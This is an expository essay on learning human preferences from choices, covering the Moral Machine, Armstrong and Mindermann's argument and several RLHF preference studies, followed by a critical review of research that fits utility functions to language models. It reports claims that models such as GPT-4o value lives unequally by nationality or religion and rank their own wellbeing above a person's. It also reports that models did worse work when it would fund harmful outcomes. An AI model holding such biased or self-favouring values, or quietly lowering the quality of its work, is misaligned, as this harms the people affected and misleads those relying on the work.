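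Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defended the original experiment in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. Each scenario varied several features at once, so someone who thought age shouldn't matter could decide on other grounds. If millions of people had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. But Awad and colleagues accepted that participants could not explicitly state a preference for equality.

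Awad and colleagues also criticised the wording of the third option, "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", because it did not mention killing and the other two did. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and asked 843 more Americans about cars that decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues pointed out that for half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

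Their other evidence came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After making 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each feature and set a slider to the middle to show that the feature shouldn't matter. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the middle for gender and fitness, but not for age or obeying the law. The age result contradicts Bigman and Gray's original survey, in which about 80 per cent chose equal treatment.

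Neither method settles the question of age. The wording of Bigman and Gray's third option may have attracted people to it. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving them to the middle. Only people who chose to explain their decisions saw the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have a single, stable set of preferences about such cases.

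The two sides agree about social status. Users favoured people of high status in their decisions but set their sliders to favour equal treatment. Awad and colleagues concluded that the decisions may have revealed an implicit bias, and that the same users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

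## Can what people want be separated from their mistakes?

Anyone who treats Moral Machine users' decisions about social status as biased and their slider settings as what they really wanted assumes that people make more mistakes when they choose than when they describe their principles. The users' answers fit the opposite assumption equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They explain behaviour using a reward function, which is a utility function over situations and actions, and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into choices, including all of the person's habits, biases and errors. An observer sees only the choices and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

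Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Explanation | What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | Tea more than coffee | Picks the option with the highest utility |
| Perverse coffee lover | Coffee more than tea | Picks the option with the lowest utility |
| Creature of habit | Neither more than the other | Picks tea regardless |

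A host who wants to please these people should serve tea to the first and coffee to the second, and can serve either to the third. Offering them lotteries over drinks wouldn't help the host tell them apart. The perverse coffee lover has the tea lover's utilities with the signs reversed and picks the lottery with the lowest expected utility, so the two make the same choice every time. The third person's habits could also match the tea lover's choices in every situation.

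Watching a whole population wouldn't help either. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) studies when the share of people choosing each option can reveal how common each type of person is. The shares can't reveal this unless every type can be paired with a different option that the type might choose. All three types here choose only tea, so no such pairing exists.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed choices. The compatible sets in earlier sections were smaller only because we assumed that respondents choose, or at least tend to choose, the option with the higher utility. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They also suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the problem remains however much behaviour we record.

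An assistant can't rule out a bad result by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

A natural way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest, and a coffee lover who perversely chooses tea sounds more complicated than a tea lover who chooses it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

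The argument starts with a lower limit on the complexity of any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour and takes only a few extra symbols, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

They then build absurd pairs that come close to this limit. One is the creature of habit, whose planner lists the person's behaviour and whose reward function is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and its planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Describing either pair takes only a few more symbols than describing the behaviour.

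They then point out that every pair has a mirror image. If we negate the reward function and have the planner reverse the sign again, the behaviour stays the same. The perverse coffee lover is therefore almost as simple as the tea lover.

Finally, they argue that a pair most of us would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to separate mistakes from wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of behaviour contains only what people would pay. A reasonable pair also implies how far each sum is from what that person should have been willing to pay for that good. Judgments about this vary between cultures, and even the same person may change their mind. If the extra information doesn't follow from the behaviour in some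 simple way, a rule that favours short explanations will select an absurd pair.

The last step is the easiest to dispute. The first three are proofs, given a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but the last is an informal argument. It shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than human behaviour, which is complicated too. If people's brains contain something like wants and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might compute it from those wants. The absurd pairs, which have to include that program, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

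The argument may also prove too much, since a similar one applies to physics. We could describe the history of the universe by putting every event into the starting conditions and adding a law that does nothing, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. Still, a physicist who only wants predictions can use either description, whereas a host has to know which drink the guest wants.

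The mirror-image explanation, that a person who picks tea prefers coffee but always chooses wrongly, is harder to dismiss. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's weight for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. If the perverse coffee lover takes three more digits to describe than the tea lover, simplicity favours the tea lover by only 8 to 1. Most of us are far more confident than that, so our confidence must come from something other than simplicity.

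Looking at how people reach their choices might help separate what they want from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If Alice estimates the strength of the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she presumably wants the money. If she judges Bob's hand from his confident manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants him to win. Both procedures can produce the same call. But to tell them apart in a real brain, we would need to know which of its processes represent "likely to win".

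### Better predictions don't reveal the mistakes

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from video clips, describes in an essay a related problem that he calls the "easy goal inference problem". Given a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

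The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a chess player would reproduce all of the player's blunders, so it could replace the player but not advise them. To do better than the player, a program needs a way to tell which moves to keep and which to correct, and more accurate predictions don't provide one. Christiano therefore regards the model of mistakes as the central part of the problem. He doubts that it would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

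He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

### Assumptions about error that we can defend

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that separating the two is hopeless. For their judgments to agree, people must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which can't be derived from observation or a preference for simple explanations. How much we can learn about what people want depends on which normative assumptions we are willing to make.

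Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that fairly modest assumptions can be enough. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c for failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it, so the doctor should treat whenever q is above c. The value of q at which the doctor starts to treat therefore reveals c. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat the same patients and their decisions would reveal nothing about c.

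The method can also allow for some kinds of error. Suppose a doctor ignores age, and half the patients with each set of symptoms are old. With one set of symptoms, 35 per cent of old patients and 5 per cent of young ones are having a heart attack, and the doctor treats them all. With another set, the figures are 18 and 2 per cent, and the doctor treats none. An observer who assumes that the doctor considers age can't explain why young patients with a 5 per cent risk get treatment and old ones with an 18 per cent risk don't. But if the observer knows that the doctor ignores age, they can average the risks to 20 and 10 per cent. The doctor's threshold for treatment lies between these averages, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack four to nine times as bad as needless treatment.

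Laidlaw and Russell prove that, under further conditions, the observer can find c even without knowing which information the doctor ignores. But they assume throughout that a correct decision is better than an incorrect one and that the doctor does as well as possible with the information used. These assumptions exclude a perverse doctor. Few people would object, but the observer is then assuming something about what the doctor wants rather than inferring it from the decisions.

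### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Researchers can test an assumed choice rule if they already know what the respondents are trying to achieve. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did this by telling people how much money each event was worth in a simple game about driving a van around a grid of 100 squares. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. After playing the game, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short driving segments. The researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, leaving 1,812 answers from 50 people.

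They compared two rules. Under the first, which most work on learning from such segments assumes, people tend to prefer the segment that collects more reward. Under the second, they tend to prefer the segment with better decisions, measured by its regret:

regret = value at the start − (reward collected + value at the end)

The value of a position is the most that the van could earn from there. Suppose each move costs $1 and the van starts ten moves from a $50 destination, so its position is worth $40. Two moves towards the destination cost $2 and lead to a position worth $42, so the regret is zero. Two moves away also cost $2 but lead to a position worth $38, so the regret is $4. The first rule scores the two segments equally, while the second scores the one towards the destination higher.

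The regret rule fitted the answers better than the reward rule, though neither predicted individual answers well. The average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual answer, was 0.57 for the regret rule, 0.62 for the reward rule and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Among pairs with the same difference in reward collected, Knox and colleagues found that people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

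The choice of rule can change the learned reward function. If we add $2 to the reward for every move, two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the reward rule predicts the same answers as before. But in a game where each move costs $1 until the van arrives, each move now earns $1, and the best plan is to drive around forever. Comparisons of equal-length segments can't distinguish these two reward functions under the reward rule, even with unlimited data, but they can under the regret rule, because the change alters which decisions are good.

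The rules also differ when luck is involved. Suppose a safe road earns nothing and a shortcut has an even chance of gaining $11 or losing $10. Someone who compares rewards without error ranks the lucky shortcut first, the safe road second and the unlucky shortcut last. They would give the same ranking if the gain were $9, even though the shortcut would then lose money on average. Someone who judges decisions ranks the shortcut, lucky or not, above the safe road if the gain is $11 and below it if the gain is $9, so their answers show whether the gamble is worth taking. The experiment included no such gambles, so it doesn't show how people would judge them.

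Knox and colleagues then trained a program on the participants' answers under each rule. Both rules led to nearly perfect driving with large sets of answers, but the regret rule did so more often with small sets. The reward rule had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help it. Without those answers, it led to worse driving than random moves.

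A researcher who assumes the wrong rule for how people choose may not notice the mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but the researcher assumes they choose by reward. The fitted numbers then measure how much worse each move is than the best available one. Every best move scores zero, whether it earns $50 or costs $1. If a road closes, the best moves change, but the old scores are still highest along the old route.

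### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Another approach is to ask people which of their choices they regret. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested six principles of rational choice, including transitivity and the independence condition for lotteries. They first asked participants whether they wanted each principle to make choices for them. Someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants accepted the principles about 85 per cent of the time. The study also included deliberately unattractive opposites, such as a rule that would choose C over A in the same situation. Participants accepted these only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

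The participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted a principle violated it about as often as those who hadn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with a principle they had accepted, the participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the principle in 13 per cent, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third.

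This is good evidence that people consider many of their own violations to be mistakes. Treating every choice as a true preference would have misrepresented those people by their own standards. But the method leaves many contradictions unresolved, and it may change what people want as well as reveal it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that existing methods involve some "education" or "preaching". In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, for example, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) show people their inconsistent choices in steps small enough to make the conflict obvious, then let them reconsider. In an older experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the researchers argued for one side.

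Reports of regret are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. A coffee lover who always acts against their own preferences would say that the tea was delicious. Learning from these reports requires assuming that people's considered statements usually reflect what they want. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that all their choices do, and most people already rely on it when they ask a friend what went wrong.

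### The same kidney patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers without any such prompting. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions included features such as the years of life each patient would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The results cover 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, all of whom gave at least 300 answers.

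In each study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and on these people picked their usual patient at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three difficult pairs, they chose the other patient 12 to 14 per cent of the time in the second study and 5 to 10 per cent in the first, though most people in the first study agreed about two of the three supposedly difficult pairs. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated question.

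These rates understate how often two answers to the same question conflict. If someone departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will differ about 24 per cent of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Changes were more common when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the person's answers gave the two patients similar scores, as we would expect from random error. Few of the changes were slips of the finger, since people went back less than 2 per cent of the time when a window in the second study asked them to confirm each choice. They might still have regretted the choice the next day.

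Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models picked the same patient across every possible pair. For comparison, they simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule. The table gives the average agreement for one type of model.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated respondent | 88.3% | 88.6% |
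| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even the simulated respondents' models disagreed on more than 11 per cent of pairs, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine the rule exactly. Real people's models disagreed on a further 7 to 9 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the simulated respondents made no errors, so a person with fixed values and some random error would show lower agreement than they did. People agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others, which is less surprising given that the models used to compare different people were based on at least 300 answers each, and so contained less error than the models of single sessions.

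People's answers are least stable on near-ties, which are also the comparisons that reveal the most about their weights. We knew that the respondent choosing flats by size and location had a weight on size between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the true weight is 0.52. The first question in the halving search tests whether the weight is above 1/2, which is a near-tie for this respondent. If they give their less usual answer, the search rules out every weight above 1/2 and can never return to the true one. The final estimate may be wrong by only 0.02, but it ranks the flat rated (2, 2) above the one rated (3, 1), even though the respondent slightly prefers the (3, 1) flat.

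That error does the respondent little harm, because they value the two flats almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an error about who should get a kidney can matter to the patients even when the respondent is indifferent between them.

### Preferences built during the survey

The changing answers could come from random error, indifference or a real change of mind. Or some people may have had no view about such patients until they took the survey, and then formed one from whatever came to mind. On this view, people partly construct their preferences when asked. The experiment with social security numbers fits this well, since people with a settled value for a box of chocolates should not have been swayed by an irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change the values people report.

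A change in people's answers doesn't prove that their underlying preferences changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the rule people used to choose between segments of behavior without changing what they wanted. Showing participants the reward or regret of each segment, or training them to use one of these measures, brought their answers close to the intended rule. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, significant only for some rules and settings. In a follow-up that tested whether training carried over to a new task, it had no effect for one of the rules, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

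Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to make people's answers match the assumptions built into the program that learns from them. It removes one source of error if people keep the same goals and only express them differently. But outside an experiment with known rewards, a researcher can't easily check that the goals have stayed the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating people's judgments of AI outputs as survey measurements, which depend partly on how the researcher asks, rather than as direct observations of stable preferences.

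If people construct a preference during a survey, they may have no earlier preference that they could misreport. A researcher can still ask whether they formed it under good conditions, such as with enough time and accurate information, but deciding which conditions count as good requires another normative assumption. That assumption matters less for the obvious kidney decisions, where people gave the same answer almost every time, than for the close ones, where the wording or the day may determine which patient they choose.

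## Do utility functions fitted to language models show what the models value?

Nobody in the kidney study answered more than 600 questions, but a language model can answer hundreds of thousands. If each question starts a new conversation, earlier answers can't affect later ones. Researchers can also repeat a question in many wordings and settings, which makes it easier to check how much a fitted utility function reveals about whatever produced the answers.

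Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the answers of 23 language models and concluded that larger models have coherent values that their developers didn't choose. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. They calculated that ratio from many one-letter answers, and GPT-4o never stated it itself.

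### Five hundred outcomes

For each question, the model was given descriptions of two outcomes and told to answer "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them, about 7 per cent, and asked about each pair ten times in each order. A program first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted scores to the results. It then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and few earlier comparisons. Adaptive pairing like this inflated reliability figures in the judging of school essays, but the researchers avoided that problem by testing the fit on separate pairs drawn at random.

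Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has its own average utility and amount of noise. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle in only about 2.5 per cent of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test also tended to have higher held-out accuracy (a correlation of 0.76). In larger models, they could also predict the utilities fairly well from the network's internal activity.

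These results rule out random answers, but they show less about fine distinctions. Suppose a utility function correctly sorts the 500 outcomes into ten equal groups by value, but orders the outcomes within each group at random. About 90 per cent of random pairs come from different groups, and the function orders half of the remaining pairs correctly by chance, so its held-out accuracy is about 95 per cent. GPT-4o's 92 per cent therefore does not guarantee that the function correctly orders similar outcomes, such as saving lives in two different countries.

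Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and the two were closer in more capable models. An exact match would give the distances between utilities the meaning they have in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But they calculated the exchange rates between lives without using lotteries.

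### From one-letter answers to ten lives for one

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues first fitted utilities to outcomes in which some number of people from a given country are saved from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people saved, and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives saved that give equal utility. In the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, American lives were worth less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. About ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

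To get from the answers to a sentence such as "GPT-4o is willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life", we have to assume that:

- averaging the answers over both orders gives the model's preference;
- the noise is normally distributed and independent between outcomes;
- utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives;
- the model treats the options as alternatives, so that saving the Japanese patient means letting the ten Americans die;
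- the same preference would guide the model when lives really depended on what it did.

The first assumption matters because models often pick whichever option comes first. In an appendix to the second version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference when they have to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked option A in both orders. It always picked the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also improved held-out accuracy for many models, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

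A model that always picks option A may still have a preference between the outcomes. If a car is worth $3,500 to the model and being listed first adds $2,000 to an option's value, the model will pick A in both orders when the car is compared with any sum of money between $1,500 and $5,500. Averaging the two orders would record an even split across that range, although the model is indifferent only at $3,500. The even split shows only that the difference in value is smaller than the effect of position.

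The logarithmic curve can magnify small errors. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. Halving a therefore squares the exchange rate. With a gap of 1.15, the rate is about 10 to 1 when a is 0.5 and about 100 to 1 when a is 0.25. If the countries have different values of a, the rate changes with the number of lives.

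Mazeika and colleagues left out any country or person whose utilities fitted the curve poorly. But a curve can fit well within the range of amounts tested and still give absurd results outside it. One chart in their first version compares the wellbeing of named individuals, measured in years of healthy life, and includes an exchange rate of 6.4 × 10²¹, though the amounts shown to GPT-4o ranged from roughly a tenth of a year to ten years.

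The first version also stated that the preferences fix the utility function up to its unit and zero point. The second version, a week later, corrected this to say that complete and transitive preferences between outcomes that are certain fix only the order of those outcomes. That order can be enough to find an exchange rate. A researcher could ask directly about one Japanese life against five, ten or twenty American lives and find the number at which the choice changes. The two-step method instead relies on distances between utilities, which depend on the assumed noise.

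### Choosing between lives or between pieces of news

Olli Järviniemi, commenting online, thought that GPT-4o's one-letter answers provided very little evidence for any of the behavior that readers would expect from the sentence about trading lives. They might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, to weight Japanese lives ten times as heavily as American lives when comparing charities, or to accept ten times as many workplace deaths in a company with American employees as in one with Japanese employees. Researchers could test each of these in a simulation.

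Another commenter added that a model's answers to such bare questions might not match what it would do in a real situation, where it would have much more context. Mazeika replied that hypothetical preferences are still worth studying, since most of us would worry if someone said they hated people from a certain country, even if we hadn't seen them harm anyone. The commenter agreed that the results were interesting and maintained only that "is willing to trade" was too strong, as Järviniemi had argued. The two positions are compatible, because a biased answer can be a warning sign even if it doesn't show how the model would act.

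A third commenter reran parts of the experiment and questioned whether the models understood the options as alternatives. One question asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, to choose between $30 and saving one Muslim who would otherwise die of a terminal illness. The model had a 68 per cent chance of choosing the money when the life was listed first, but was almost certain to choose the life when the money was listed first. Its average chance of choosing the life across both orders was about 66 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for saving the life.

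When GPT-4o mini was asked why it chose the money, its answer referred to the tangible benefit of $30 and the lack of context about the person saved. The commenter suspected that the model was comparing two pieces of news. Someone is always recovering from an illness, so news of one more recovery changes little, whereas an unexpected $30 is good news. Mazeika cautioned that models often make up reasons for their choices afterwards, so the explanation alone is weak evidence.

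The commenter then rewrote the options so that each also stated what happened to the other group. In one option, for example, 600 Christians survived and 500 Muslims died, and in the other, the 500 Muslims survived and the 600 Christians died. With both outcomes stated in the $30 question, GPT-4o mini picked the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time in either order. When the commenter repeated the full exchange-rate calculation with the new wording, the differences between nationalities and between religions became much smaller for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but they didn't disappear.

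The apparent selfishness also depended on wording. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o mini put a much higher value on years of healthy life for "you" than on the same years for "you" described as an AI assistant. In those answers, "you" on its own may not have referred to an AI system.

Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news, relative to an assumed baseline. The options weren't meant to be mutually exclusive, and Mazeika accepted that the paper should have made this clearer. Options that state what happened to both groups describe different states of the world, so different utilities would not be surprising. Mazeika also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

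This reply defends the fitted utilities but weakens the claim about the value of lives. In the commenter's example, news that doctors have cured a Nigerian of malaria is simply good, because malaria is common in Nigeria. The same news about an American also suggests that there may be an outbreak in the United States. Someone could therefore prefer the first piece of news while valuing both lives equally. Mazeika answered that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so news of a recovery carries no such extra information.

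Mazeika also argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" made the options clearly exclusive. The commenter asked whether the published chart had used that phrase, since the released code suggested that it hadn't. The commenter also asked why spelling out both outcomes had changed the results so much if the original wording was already clear. Mazeika's last reply answered neither question.

The malaria argument may not explain GPT-4o's answers, but the change in its answers after the rewording is still evidence against the ten-to-one figure. If GPT-4o valued lives at a fixed ratio and had read the original question as a choice about whom to save, stating the consequences should have made little difference. A later version of the paper lists a related limitation, which is that each model may assume a different baseline. For example, a model that assumed cancer was already cured might give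 a low utility to news of a cure.

### The attempt to reproduce the $30 answer

Mazeika also tried the $30 question, and GPT-4o mini always picked the life. Mazeika added that the sums of money were at the bottom of the fitted ranking, so they had hardly affected the exchange rates. The commenter already knew this from running the experiment, and had used the $30 question only to illustrate how a model might misread the options.

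When the commenter tried again, GPT-4o mini gave inconsistent results for the same input. Its probabilities sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. One set of probabilities often lasted for several requests in a row. Mazeika had seen no such problem and had obtained nearly identical exchange rates on repeated runs. The commenter pointed out that a researcher who records only the chosen letters can't see the probabilities change.

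They didn't determine what had happened with this question. The change in the exchange rates under the new wording matters more, and it doesn't depend on that explanation.

They also disagreed about errors in the fitted ranking. The commenter noticed that it sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, although the models got such questions right when asked directly. Mazeika considered a few swaps between neighbouring sums normal with noisy data and a limited number of comparisons. The commenter suggested building in the assumption that more of a good thing is better, after checking that the models' direct answers agreed with it. Each answer would then give information about many other pairs, as with baskets of bread and cheese.

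### Seven versions of the same outcome

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether small changes to an outcome move a model's preferences in the right direction. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each resulting seven-step "ladder" was meant to change a single feature. Human checkers asked for revisions to 35 ladders, and a second language model tested whether the steps were in order and changed only that feature. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

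Ajayi and colleagues then asked the models to choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, repeating each question 20 times. For each ladder and statement, a curve shows how often the model picks each of the seven steps over the statement. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the percentage of 3,000 curves that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before the answer.

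| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but larger models didn't consistently do better. The largest model did worse than Mini in both conditions, and Nano with reasoning did better than either of the larger models without it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that coherence simply grows with scale, although three models from one family are a small sample.

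The low pass rates can be consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' high accuracy, because a curve has six steps where it could fall and one small dip is enough to fail it. If each step independently had a 90 per cent chance of not falling, only 53 per cent of curves would pass. Most random pairs among 500 varied outcomes are also much easier to compare than neighbouring steps on a ladder, so a model can have a clear order for very different outcomes and still get small improvements wrong.

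Both passing and failing the test can be misleading. A model that always picks the fixed statement, whichever step it is paired with, produces a flat curve and passes without showing any sensitivity to the feature. A model that consistently disagreed with the checkers about what counts as an improvement would fail, even though some utility function might fit its answers perfectly. The checks on the ladders make such disagreement less likely, but another language model did most of the checking.

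### The same question inside a news article

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities changed with the way the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts of unrelated programming work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

Exchange rates can change greatly even when the correlation over hundreds of varied outcomes remains strong. The fitted utilities ran from about −3 to 3. Moving one country's curve by 0.3, a twentieth of that range, would barely affect the correlation. But if a is 0.25 for that country, the same shift would change the exchange rate by a factor of 3.3.

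Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead of the wording. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which could reason before choosing. They compared the choices the models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script with those made without a writing task.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices made under every pair of tasks, and found a significant change in 37 per cent of cases. All five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the Global North when they had no task. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, changed least often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often.

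The other experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The order of broad categories stayed much the same from task to task, but the order within a category often changed. Exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of 10 to 1 in one setting into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1 in another. A change of this size can also reverse a weaker preference. If two American lives match one Japanese life in one setting, dividing the rate by 2.47 makes an American life worth slightly more than a Japanese one.

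A model whose choices depend on the task might still have stable values. A person who writes a video script for someone else may express opinions that suit the presenter, and a model could do the same. As with the supervisor who preferred different meeting places on different days, a separate utility function may fit each setting well, but then a researcher can't assume that the function from one setting applies to the others. Answers given without a task aren't a neutral average of the answers given across tasks, as the shift towards the Global North shows.

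### Do the utilities predict behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities with models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility about 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking isn't an artefact of answering "A" or "B", but the models were still only stating preferences about hypothetical situations. Several commenters argued that the experiment compared two ways of asking the same thing. Mazeika replied that what a language model writes is effectively what it does.

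Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted four utility functions for each of seven models, covering religions, animal species, countries and political policies. All 28 fits had a held-out accuracy above 0.85, and the average was 0.944.

Each function covered only one subject, so this accuracy can't come from telling subjects apart. For religions, species and countries, the outcomes differed in the number of lives saved, which may have made many pairs easy. The policies didn't involve numbers of lives, yet average accuracy for policies was still 0.921. The order of similar outcomes can therefore be quite predictable when the question is always asked the same way.

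The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two pieces was better, without being told which outcome each was for.

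If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the judges should have preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome. They did so in 51.2 per cent of the decided cases (95 per cent confidence interval: 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The table compares this result with the results of other changes to the instructions.

| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the work |
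|---|---|
| Higher-ranked instead of lower-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added encouragement to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better work and the judges could recognise it, so a lack of either ability doesn't explain the result for the ranked outcomes. The confidence interval is also consistent with at most a small average effect.

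The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, which shows that consequences can affect the quality of their work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result may reflect training against particular kinds of harm more than a general effort to bring about preferred outcomes.

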